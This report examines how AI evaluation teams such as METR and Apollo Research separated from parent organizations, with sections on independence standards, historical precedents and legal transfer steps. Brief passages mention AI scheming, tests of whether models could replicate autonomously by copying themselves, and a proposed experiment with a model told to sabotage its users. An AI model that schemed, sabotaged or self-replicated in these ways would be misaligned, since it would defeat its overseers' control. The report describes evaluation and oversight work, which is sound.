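# Spinning AI evaluation teams out of their parent organizations

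## What an evaluation spin-out is and what independence means

An AI evaluation spin-out is an organization that tests AI systems, or the safety practices of the companies that build them, and that began as a team inside a parent organization. The parent may be a research nonprofit, a university laboratory or a charity that lent the team its legal status. The team becomes a separate legal entity with its own board, staff and accounts. METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and LMArena, four of the best-known evaluators, have all done this since 2023. All four describe their work as independent or neutral, but an evaluator can be independent of its former parent and much less independent of the companies whose models it tests or the people who pay it.

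### What evaluators do and who uses their reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its staff measure what agents can do, from suggesting small code edits to running AI research on their own. More recently, they have looked at whether an agent might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain that behavior. They want to know whether the companies that build the models are on track to lose control of them.

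Apollo Research works on scheming, its term for AI systems that covertly pursue goals they should not have. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024. *About Apollo* describes a pilot, announced in 2026, in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months and prepare two public reports. The field calls outsiders who have access close to an employee's "embedded evaluators". Epoch AI builds and runs benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), including FrontierMath in mathematics. LMArena runs a website where the public compares models head to head and ranks them.

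These are very different jobs. A mistake on LMArena's leaderboard might lead a firm to buy the second-best chatbot, but being wrong about whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring could matter far more.

Developers themselves use evaluation results. When LMArena announced that it was starting a company, its founders wrote that AI companies want neutral evaluation to speed up model development. Governments use the results too. METR, for example, has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks business customers, insurers and investors may also start to demand outside audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Most of these readers cannot repeat the tests, because the developer decides who can test an unreleased model. Those without access have to rely on the evaluator's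 account.

Developers also test their own models, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025) describes three alternatives: governments design the tests themselves, governments work with contractors, or third parties design the tests with grant funding. According to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding their work with third parties amid doubts about the field's science and independence.

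### Three things that are not spin-outs

A developer can have its in-house testers report to the board or a safety committee instead of to the people shipping the product, but they are still employees, and the company under test decides whether they keep their jobs. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A few months later, OpenAI fired three safety employees. They allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

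A new organization founded by a developer's former employees is a separate case. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, left in October 2024, and in January 2026 announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new nonprofit that was never part of OpenAI. AVERI does not conduct evaluations itself. Brundage told Kahn that it is a think tank, which works on auditing standards and on policies that would push developers to accept audits. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, some of it from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

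A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, remains part of the state. It answers to ministers, which raises questions about politics that a private evaluator doesn't face. The two kinds of organization can still have ties, as the UK institute both partners with METR and funds it.

### The four ties

An evaluator can have ties to its parent organization, the developer it tests, its funders, and people its staff know. Becoming a separate legal entity addresses only the ties to the parent.

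METR's departure from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, in December 2023 did not end its ties to AI companies or its reliance on donors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their systems and credits for free use of their models, which its staff use for research and engineering as well as tests. Donations fund it, including from The Audacious Project and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

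METR manages those remaining ties by taking no money from AI companies, refusing donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and publishing a conflict-of-interest policy. But these are METR's own choices, and an evaluator with the same legal form could choose differently.

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including model evaluations for the last two. It also lists about $47.8 million since June 2022 from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is more than 95%, by value, of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount.

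A spin-out can regain ties to its parent after it leaves. LMArena began at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of California system now has a financial stake in the company. In January 2026, LMArena raised $150 million in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and by UC Investments, which manages the university system's assets, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

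### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have dealt with the problem of independence for much longer than AI evaluators have, and their terms also fit AI evaluation well. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also known as independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had been compromised. This third party is hypothetical and need not be an accountant, but knows the relevant facts and weighs them impartially.

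An auditor needs both. As the International Federation of Accountants puts it in IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, "independence of mind is not enough".

An evaluator's actual independence can easily differ from how independent it looks. An evaluator with shares in a developer might report honestly, and one with no visible connection might soften a finding to keep its access. Outsiders can't inspect anyone's state of mind, so the public argument is mostly about appearance. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety.

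In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same charge against the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations. He argues that the same people appear repeatedly on boards and elsewhere, and that, with a few exceptions, the members developed with effective altruism money. One of the recurring names is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was earlier a founding advisor at Transluce, another research group.

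Overlaps like these bear on whether an evaluator appears independent, but they don't establish that anyone changed a result. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since a donor who worries about catastrophe might prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. IESBA's test is met only if an informed outsider would think it likely that objectivity has suffered. A shared donor seems weaker grounds for that conclusion than a stake in the developer's profits, though a reader who distrusts the whole movement may not see much difference.

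IESBA sorts the threats to independence into five categories, and each has a ready counterpart in AI evaluation:

- Self-interest, where a financial or other interest sways judgment: an evaluator owns AI stocks, as Epoch AI does within a diversified portfolio.
- Self-review, where someone has to judge earlier work of their own: an evaluator helps a developer write its safety policy and later grades that policy.
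- Advocacy, where someone promotes a client's position to the point of losing objectivity: an evaluator defends a developer's launch in public, then tests the next model.
- Familiarity, where a long or close relationship breeds sympathy: an embedded evaluator spends months beside the engineers whose claims are under test.
- Intimidation, where real or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively: a developer hints that a harsh report will cost the evaluator its early access next time.

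One arrangement can create several of these threats. Embedded work creates a familiarity threat, and also an intimidation threat if the developer can end the placement at will. Where a threat is too high, IESBA gives the accountant three options: eliminate the circumstance that creates it, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. A spin-out takes the first option, but it eliminates only threats that come from the parent. If the parent is a charity that builds no AI, it may have created few such threats.

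### Grades of independence in ISO/IEC 17020

An international standard grades the independence of inspection bodies, which check products, plants and processes against set requirements. ISO (2026) published the third and current edition, ISO/IEC 17020:2026, in March 2026, and replaced Types A, B and C with Type A and Type non-A. In the 2012 text, as SafetyCulture reproduces it, Type A covered third-party inspection and Type B covered an in-house unit that inspected only for its parent organization. Inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* by UKAS, the UK's accreditation service, so the old types will remain in use for a while.

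Every type of inspection body must be impartial, but the degree of independence can vary. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from the vehicle inspectors' association CITA, draws this distinction. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation authority NATA, sets out the conditions clause by clause.

A Type A body must be independent of the parties involved, which now include purchasers and regulators. Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the item under inspection, or similar competing items. The body may not belong to a legal entity that does any of these things. Links to such an entity through common owners, board appointees or senior managers also disqualify the body if they give any ability to influence the outcome of an inspection. So does a contract that gives the other entity control.

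A body that misses any of these conditions is Type non-A. It must keep inspection adequately separate from its other activities, and no one may inspect an item they made unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it. A body can be Type A for some of its work and non-A for the rest.

The standard fits AI evaluation only loosely, because there is often no fixed requirement to test against, but it is still a useful yardstick. A developer's in-house team could never be rated A, but an evaluation team inside a nonprofit that builds no AI could meet the conditions on ownership and management while still part of its parent, so separating would not raise its rating.

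Other things might lower it. METR's staff use developers' models in their own engineering, and "use" is on the forbidden list. An accreditor might excuse this because the models are ordinary work tools, but free use at the developer's discretion is harder to excuse than use at full price. Apollo Research is building a tool to monitor AI agents, so if its evaluators assess a developer's own monitoring, they will be judging a competitor to Apollo's tool.

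### The AI cases

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was the parent in two of the four cases. Impala Digital's *Rethink Priorities* lists both Epoch and Apollo Research among the projects that it fiscally sponsored or incubated in 2023. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives donations for a project with no charitable status of its own and provides the project's legal structure and administration. An old Apollo Research donations page therefore directs donors to Rethink Priorities. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its sponsor for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

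Epoch AI's date is less clear. The history in its *Making sense of AI* does not give one, but by about early 2025 an older version of its *Our Funding* described it as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. LMArena came out of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and took the legal name Arena Intelligence Inc., according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. It incorporated in April 2025 and shortened its public name to Arena in January 2026, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*.

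| Evaluator | Parent | Year of separation | Present legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) |
| Apollo Research | Rethink Priorities (fiscal sponsor) | 2026 | Public benefit corporation |
| Epoch AI | Rethink Priorities (sponsor or incubator) | Between 2023 and early 2025 | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) |
| LMArena, now Arena | University of California, Berkeley | 2025 | For-profit company |

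None of these parents is a developer. A search found no case, up to December 2026, of an evaluation team leaving a developer as a unit, with its staff and work intact. The nearest candidate, reported in Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), is former employees starting their own venture, which is closer to AVERI than to METR. The AI cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about leaving a charity or a university, but no direct evidence about leaving the company under test. Individuals do move between developers and evaluators, in both directions. Barnes left OpenAI before founding the team that became METR. Two of the three employees whom OpenAI fired in 2026 had moved the other way. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, as the three recount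 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

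## Deciding whether a team should leave its parent

An evaluation team might leave its parent because the parent gains or loses from the results, because developers won't share secrets with the parent, because the team has outgrown it or does different work, or because a funder or a law requires a separate body. Leaving takes money and time, so it is worth checking that the reason is real.

### Checking the reasons

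A parent has a stake in the results if it sells the product under test or a competing one, owns part of a company that does, or campaigns for a policy that the findings could help or hurt. It also matters whether the parent's managers can respond to a finding they dislike by editing or delaying the report, cutting the team's budget or replacing its head. Nobody needs to prove that they have done so, and the pressure can be strong without bad intent. In a June 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, METR's founder Beth Barnes described testers inside AI companies as "always sprinting", because unfinished evaluations could hold up a launch.

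Secrecy is a good reason to leave only if a developer has refused to share something because of the parent, for example because the parent builds rival models. Developers also refuse for reasons that a new legal entity wouldn't fix. METR was already a separate nonprofit and still had poor access. It had proposed that developers share anything they don't keep compartmentalized internally. Barnes argued that if 1,000 employees already know something, telling three people at METR an anonymized version adds very little risk. She blamed the poor access partly on chaos at the smaller companies and on bureaucracy and lawyers at the larger ones, and partly on METR, which hadn't yet pushed very hard.

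A team has probably outgrown its parent if the parent's board can't judge the team's work, if the parent's pay scale can't attract the people the team needs, or if the team has become the larger part of the organization. Doing different work from the parent is a weaker reason to leave on its own, since plenty of charities run unrelated projects without trouble.

A requirement from a funder or a legislature is the easiest reason to leave to check, because someone should be able to produce the text. The team may be able to meet the requirement without separating. For example, a commenter on *ElizabethBarnes's Quick Takes*, where Barnes was raising money for METR, pointed out that some grantmakers fund only or mainly 501(c)(3) charities. A team inside such a charity can usually already receive that money through its parent.

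### What the team loses

A small team that leaves its parent loses the shared payroll, accounts, lawyers and office, so it has to pay for its own and find someone to run them. After METR separated, Barnes became head of research and a colleague became executive director, but by June 2025 Barnes was chief executive. At that time, METR was also considering hiring a head of operations.

Hiring can be harder still. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that METR roughly matched the cash pay at AI companies but had no equity to offer, and that it was struggling to hire even a senior software engineer. A small organization also has fewer experienced people to teach new staff. She said hiring had limited METR's growth more than fundraising had, although she wrote in her fundraising post that money constrained recruiting to some degree. These problems come mostly from competing with AI companies, so the team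 would have had many of them inside a charity too. They would be much worse for a team leaving a developer, because its staff would give up their future equity.

The team also gives up its parent's name, which may have helped it get access to people and opportunities, and any reserves the parent could have lent it in a bad year.

In return, a team that leaves can choose its own work and change direction quickly. Barnes gave the example of an experiment METR was considering on itself. It would replace all the models its staff use with one instructed to sabotage them, then see what happened. She thought METR was far more likely to try this than Google DeepMind.

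### How ARC Evals became METR

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, had founded ARC the year before to study the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Barnes told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that the work began with talking to Christiano and thinking about what a good developer should do. From about late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and a colleague, Hjalmar Wijk, worked on what became responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states in advance what would make it stop building more capable models.

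OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and Anthropic did the same with Claude. The staff wanted to know whether a model could replicate autonomously, meaning keep running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to copy itself. They put the model in a loop where it could run code and control a browser, and they stepped in when an action might do harm. If the model sent an email, for example, a researcher received it instead of the target and wrote the reply. In March 2023 the team concluded that the versions it had tested didn't appear capable of replicating.

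The team, called ARC Evals, described itself on its website as a small group of employees and contractors run by Barnes, with advice from Christiano and from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It said the project was "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

ARC Evals became METR in December 2023. METR described the move as the end of an "incubation period" at ARC and the start of a standalone nonprofit, which suggests that ARC never meant to keep the team permanently. Barnes told Filan only that the project "became increasingly a real organization", then a separate thing, and then METR. In these accounts, neither METR nor Barnes gave independence as a reason or mentioned a demand from a funder, a developer or the law.

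The team's growth and its different work are the reasons for leaving ARC that best fit the facts. ARC's main research was theoretical, while Barnes's team ran experiments, dealt with companies and advised on policy. ARC had no AI products, so a bad evaluation result couldn't hurt its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the team access to their models while it was part of ARC, so its connection to ARC doesn't seem to have deterred them.

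Independence from developers did matter to the team. ARC Evals wrote that the decision to build or release a catastrophically dangerous AI "can't lie only with the company that creates it". Barnes told Filan that the ability to judge whether an evaluation is any good should exist outside the companies. But the team already had this independence when it started at ARC, so Barnes's departure from OpenAI in 2022 mattered more for it than the split from ARC.

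The split left much unchanged. METR's website continued to list Karnofsky and Christiano, who was still ARC's chief executive, as advisers. METR has said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because it worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. In the interview with Filan, published more than seven months after the split, Barnes said that METR had "very little ability" to provide independent oversight, largely because developers had no obligation to give it access.

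### Three older separations

ARC had little to gain or lose from its team's results. In three older US cases, the parent had a much clearer conflict.

#### RAND and Douglas Aircraft, 1948

The US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with Douglas Aircraft, to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war. Douglas sold military aircraft to the Air Forces, so it could profit from the advice RAND gave them. A council of aircraft company executives oversaw the project. This gave Douglas's competitors a voice, but the industry as a whole still had influence over RAND.

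RAND became a nonprofit corporation on May 14, 1948, and took over the contract from Douglas on November 1, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. RAND's *Our History* gives no reason for the split. One reason was that after two years the project had grown large enough for a permanent organization to look practical. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* adds that government authorities agreed by 1948 that RAND should be more independent, and it describes no dispute over the decision. An interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan it guaranteed gave the new corporation $1 million in operating capital.

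The separation ended Douglas's control and gave RAND its own trustees, offices and administration, but the Air Force was still its main client. RAND still sometimes told the Air Force things it didn't want to hear. When the Air Force asked in 1951 for help choosing overseas bases for its bombers, RAND's team told it to worry more about whether the bombers could survive a Soviet attack, which would have meant abandoning or fortifying many of those bases. RAND's anniversary history, *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), recounts this with pride. It also includes an essay by Carl Builder, a longtime RAND analyst, who wrote that people with radical ideas had to get past "a nervous management" before they could argue with the Air Force.

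#### Aerospace and Space Technology Laboratories, 1960

In 1954, the Air Force wanted ballistic missiles quickly, so it hired a private firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to set specifications for the Thor and Atlas missiles and direct the companies that built them. The firm's largest shareholder was Thompson Products, which made missile components. To limit the conflict of interest, the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from development and production contracts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's "Nonprofits" (1961).

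This didn't reassure the other contractors, who had to open their technical data to a firm that might compete with them as soon as the ban ended. In late 1958, Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division became a separate corporation, Space Technology Laboratories (STL). The rest of the firm merged with Thompson Products, and the merged company owned all of STL. Simon Ramo, one of the founders, told a House committee in 1959 that STL had to earn a "reasonable return" on its owner's investment. The committee concluded that if STL was to have any future with the Air Force, it "must be converted to a nonprofit institution".

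STL's owner wanted to keep making a profit. A review group under Clark Millikan of Caltech favored a new, noncompetitive organization, so the Air Force sponsored one, the Aerospace Corporation. The magazine's follow-up article, *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961), describes how Congress and the Air Force reached this decision. Aerospace had no tie to a manufacturer and no shareholders, though it still depended on the Air Force for its work. Critics attacked its staff's pay almost at once, and a congressional committee recommended cutting its 1962 budget from $35.2 million to $30.2 million.

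There is no sign that STL's advice was bad. Thor and Atlas exceeded their performance specifications and were ready in record time, and Millikan's group thought STL had done a good job. The problem was mostly appearance. According to the follow-up article, a profit-making company in this position can make an honest decision and still be accused of serving itself, and it is less useful once its contractors lose confidence in it.

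STL is the closest precedent here for an evaluation team inside an AI developer. It was banned from competing and, from 1958, had its own corporate identity, but neither was enough while a manufacturer owned it.

#### The Safety Board and the Department of Transportation, 1975

The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967 as part of the new US Department of Transportation. The law that created the Board made its decisions independent of the Secretary of Transportation, but the Board relied on the department for money and administration. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules and inspections the Board had to examine after a crash.

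In 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board was free to say what was wrong and recommended changes to the design, but it could not make the FAA act. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of a binding order. In March 1974, the same kind of failure brought down another DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation in April 1975. Congress explained in the Act that the Board might have to criticize other agencies, and could do so properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from them. The Board now had to send its budget requests to Congress at the same time as to the President, so that Congress could see what it had asked for. The Secretary of Transportation had to answer the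 Board's recommendations within 90 days. The Board still couldn't order anyone to follow them, and the President still chose its members.

### Alternatives to leaving

A protected internal unit is the cheapest alternative to leaving. Space Technology Laboratories and the early National Transportation Safety Board both had formal protections, but their parents had a stake in the findings, and Congress decided the protections weren't enough. ARC Evals was walled off from the rest of ARC, and this seems to have caused no trouble with developers, probably because ARC had so little to gain from the results.

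An evaluation team can be useful while it remains inside a developer. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that people inside a company can get safety measures into its products, run tests when it won't cooperate with outsiders, and blow the whistle if it misleads a regulator. She also thought that companies select to some extent against people with very strong principles, which would make whistleblowing less likely. An internal team can improve what the developer knows about its own models, but outsiders still have to rely on the developer's account of what the team found.

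A government institute can have legal powers that no charity has, such as the Safety Board's power to compel testimony. But a government institute works under political pressure, and Barnes worried that it might not outlast the administration that set it up. She also found that developers treat work with a small nonprofit as lower stakes, while work with a government brings in lawyers and government relations staff.

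Pay is an old problem for government bodies. In 1961, some members of Congress wanted the government to build its own technical teams instead of paying nonprofits such as Aerospace. The Air Force rejected the idea, arguing that nonprofits were the best way to get the competence and objectivity it needed. The House Appropriations Committee called such contracts largely "a subterfuge" to get around civil service salaries, and the two could both be right. AI companies now pay far more than governments do, so an institute on ordinary government salaries would face the same problem.

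Universities have long hosted sensitive work. In fiscal 1960, about 35% of the US Defense Department's $370 million in contracts with nonprofits went to universities and colleges, and another 27% went to research centers with campus ties, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A university also has its own reputation and usually doesn't sell AI models.

Academic incentives may fit evaluation poorly, though. Barnes told Filan that building good tests is tedious, and that researchers get a reasonable share of the credit for careless work. She recalled that when she looked at datasets behind confident claims about what models can't do, perhaps 20% of the answers seemed wrong. Students and faculty also need to publish, which is hard to do under the nondisclosure agreements that developers ask for. Universities are probably better suited to inventing methods than to testing unreleased models on a deadline.

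### A decision test

The questions below start with the parent's stake in the results, because the older cases suggest that internal protections don't cure it.

1. **Does the parent gain or lose from the findings?** If it does, the team should leave or stop calling its work independent.
2. **Does a law or a funder require a separate body?** If the written requirement really says so, the team has to leave or give up the work or the money.
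3. **Has a developer withheld something because of the parent?** The team should first try a wall, with separate files, staff and confidentiality agreements. It should leave if the developer still refuses, and if the developer will commit in writing to share the material with a separate organization.
4. **Is the parent holding the work back?** Slow hiring, unsuitable pay or a board that doesn't understand the work are good reasons to leave, if the parent can't or won't fix them.
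5. **Would the planned separation remove the problem?** A subsidiary with the same owner would fail here, as STL did.
6. **Can the team survive alone?** It needs perhaps a year's money, someone to run the organization, and agreement from key staff and developers to come along. If it lacks these, it should delay the move.

If the answers to the first four questions are all no, the team should stay. The last two questions apply only to a team that has a reason to leave.

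Suppose an AI developer employs fifteen people to evaluate its models for dangerous abilities. They report to an executive who is also responsible for launch dates, and the company cites their results when it tells governments that a model is safe. The parent has a stake in the findings, so by the test's first question, the team should leave. Moving the team to a subsidiary wouldn't be enough, and neither would moving it to a nonprofit whose board and budget the developer controls.

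Leaving the parent is the hard part. The Air Force could force the change in STL's role because it was the customer, and Congress could move the Safety Board by passing a law. Fifteen employees have no such power. If the developer refuses to let the team go, its members can only resign one by one and lose their access. It may be more realistic for the developer to keep a team that finds and fixes problems before launch, while a separate organization with its own access does the testing that outsiders will rely on. Until that organization exists, the developer should present the team's results as its own.

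Now suppose six people do similar tests inside a research charity. The charity builds no AI, takes no money from developers and doesn't campaign on AI policy. Two developers already share unreleased models with the team under agreements that keep the files away from the charity's other staff. No funder has asked for a separation, and the charity's administrators handle payroll and contracts well.

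This team should stay with the charity. Leaving would take months of its members' time and would make them no more independent of the two developers, though they might like to have their own name and board. The answer would change if the charity began campaigning for a ban on advanced AI, because the team's findings could then help or hurt its cause. It would also change if the team grew to thirty people and the charity's board could no longer follow the work. The team could prepare for a possible move by keeping separate accounts and asking developers for agreements that would carry over to a new organization.

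## Choosing a legal form and transferring staff, property and money

A team that leaves its parent has to choose a legal form, which affects how much it can take with it. If it becomes a charity, the parent can usually give it the money and software it already uses. If it becomes a company, it has to buy the software, and most of the donated money stays with the parent.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

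Apollo Research and Epoch AI both began as projects of a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities. In the most complete kind of sponsorship, which US lawyers call Model A, the project isn't a legal entity. The sponsor receives the donations, employs the staff, signs the contracts and owns whatever the project makes. A written agreement sets out each side's duties, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). Donors get a tax deduction because they are giving to an existing charity. Apollo Research asked its donors to earmark their gifts by email.

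The sponsor can do a lot of work for its projects. In 2024, Rethink Priorities supported ten projects with 39 staff and $6.4 million in direct costs, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). It ran seven hiring rounds for them and made six visa applications.

In exchange, the sponsor must have real control over the project. US law doesn't define fiscal sponsorship, but Business Law Today warns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can treat a badly run one as a "mere conduit", which causes problems for donors and both organizations. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) uses the term "variance power" for a sponsor's legal ownership of a project's funds and final authority over their use. The governance page of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another team at Rethink Priorities, said the institute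 was accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. A sponsored evaluator may choose its own research and have its own name and website, but the sponsor's board can legally overrule it.

The sponsor also has to agree to the exit. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship Exits* warns that if the agreement has no termination clause, project leaders may have little recourse when the sponsor doesn't want them to go. The sponsor could even dismiss them and keep the money, as long as it spent the money on the project's purposes. A team should read its agreement before telling anyone it is leaving.

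### Why a charity can't give its assets to a company

When a project leaves to become a charity, the sponsor transfers the assets as a grant. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* says the sponsor should first check that the new body has 501(c)(3) status, is in good standing and has purposes that match the project's. A for-profit company would not pass these checks because it cannot have 501(c)(3) status.

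US tax law doesn't let a charity's earnings benefit private shareholders or other insiders. Suppose a charity sells software worth $1 million for $100,000 to a company owned by the charity's project leaders. The owners have gained $900,000 that donors gave for a public purpose, and the charity could lose its tax exemption. If the buyer had substantial influence over the charity, section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code also taxes the buyer 25% of the $900,000, and another 200% if the buyer doesn't correct the transaction in time.

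Paying fair value avoids this because the charity receives cash equal to the software's value and must still spend it on its charitable purposes. Treasury regulations presume the price is fair if directors with no stake in the deal approve it in advance, rely on proper evidence such as an appraisal, and record their reasons. The IRS can still challenge the price, but an outside valuation puts both sides in a much better position to defend it.

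Donated cash is harder to transfer, because a company paying a fair price for it would have to give back the same amount. A charity can't simply give a company its bank balance, but it can pay the company for research or fund a specific charitable project there.

### Three legal forms compared

In the United States, an evaluation team leaving its parent will usually become a charity, a public benefit corporation (PBC) or an ordinary company. The table uses Delaware's rules for PBCs and ordinary companies because many US startups incorporate there.

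| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the board | Usually the existing directors, who choose their successors; sometimes voting members | Shareholders; investors often negotiate seats | Shareholders; investors often negotiate seats |
| Who may receive profit | Nobody; any surplus goes back into the work | Shareholders | Shareholders |
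| What capital it can raise | Donations, grants and loans, but no shares | Shares, loans and some grants | Shares and loans; grants are rarer |
| What the public can inspect | Annual tax return and exemption application, but not most donors' names | Very little while it is private | Very little while it is private |

All three can sell their services. Epoch AI is a charity and does paid work for developers, so charitable status doesn't rule out a financial tie to the companies an evaluator tests.

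The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter. This gives them legal protection if they turn down profitable work that would harm the mission. The public has little power to make them do so, because only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a private company those who sue must own at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders can also vote to drop the public purpose. The company must report to shareholders on how it is serving its purpose, but the law doesn't require it to publish the report.

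A company can choose to publish more and raise far more money. LMArena, an ordinary company, raised $150 million in one round. A PBC can sell shares too, so a team that only wants investors gives up little by choosing a PBC over an ordinary company.

### The steps of a separation

Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* explains how a project moves from its sponsor to a new charity. *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)* (Balderson, 2026) describes how Hive, a small nonprofit, took about nine months to separate from its project Sentient Futures. Balderson thinks three to five months would often be enough, and that the hardest part was deciding to separate and having the conversation.

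The team starts by incorporating the new body and appointing its board, because the new body can't sign contracts until it legally exists. Most of the directors should have no role at the parent. While the project is still running inside the sponsor, the new body needs a legal name slightly different from the project's. Otherwise donors may not know which of the two is asking for money, and a state regulator could see the confusion as a sign of fraud.

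A new charity then applies for tax-exempt status. The project normally stays inside the sponsor until the IRS approves the application, because the sponsor will want to see that approval before transferring anything. Some sponsors will transfer sooner with extra legal protections. Sentient Futures switched to an arrangement in which Hive passed grants on to the new entity while it waited for approval. A PBC doesn't need to apply, but it can't receive the assets as a gift.

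Astera Institute's *Explore fiscal sponsorship* points out that a sponsored project's staff are legally the sponsor's employees, so they need new contracts. In the US, their old employment often ends on a fixed date, and they may have no guarantee of a job at the new organization. According to *Transfers in and out*, the old sponsor must pay for their unused leave unless the new employer takes it on. In the UK, the law generally moves employees automatically, on their existing terms, when the activity they work in moves to a new employer. Anyone on a work visa needs the new organization to be able to sponsor it, and arranging that can easily take longer than the rest of their move.

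Restricted grants are gifts that the donor has limited to a purpose or a period. The team should read every grant agreement and ask each funder for written consent to move the remaining money. The Astera Institute notes that a transfer can fail because it goes against donors' original intentions. Money that no longer meets its restrictions may have to go back to the donor. Rethink Priorities returned $1.7 million to contributors in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024, though its accounts don't explain why. Funders also need a clear explanation of which organization is which. Some of Hive's funders weren't sure whether Hive and Sentient Futures were the same organization.

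The team needs to list its intellectual property (code, test questions, datasets, web domains and trademarks) and find out who owns each item. A developer that paid for a benchmark may have rights in it. If the new body is a charity, the sponsor can include the property in its grant. If the new body is a company, the valuation happens at this stage.

An AI evaluator also has confidentiality agreements with developers, and in a sponsored project the sponsor is the party to them. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the sponsor may need other parties' approval before it transfers confidential information. The new organization's agreements with developers should therefore take effect on the day the staff move. If one is late, researchers could lose the right to open their own notes on an unreleased model. A developer can use the new agreement to ask for worse terms, or can end the relationship,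 so it is better to learn each developer's position early.

The sponsor will probably keep some cash for bills that haven't arrived yet. Nonprofit Law Blog gives three months as an example. In a transfer agreement on file with the Los Angeles City Clerk (2015), the outgoing sponsor subtracted 7.5% of the project's cash, among other deductions, before paying the rest. The two sides must also decide who pays for a lawsuit that neither foresaw. One compromise is for the new charity to accept such debts only up to the value of what it received.

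Services shared with the parent usually end last. Sentient Futures had to move its bank accounts, email, passwords and databases, and reapply for nonprofit software discounts. This work is mostly tedious, but an evaluator should take email and file storage seriously, because if the parent's administrators can still open the team's files, they can read AI developers' secrets.

### Apollo Research's conversion

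Apollo Research announced its launch in 2023 with a team of eight in London and Rethink Priorities as its sponsor. It planned to leave the sponsorship within 6 to 12 months and hadn't settled on a legal form. A public benefit corporation was one possibility, depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether Apollo could find a product that made money and improved safety. It said it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money.

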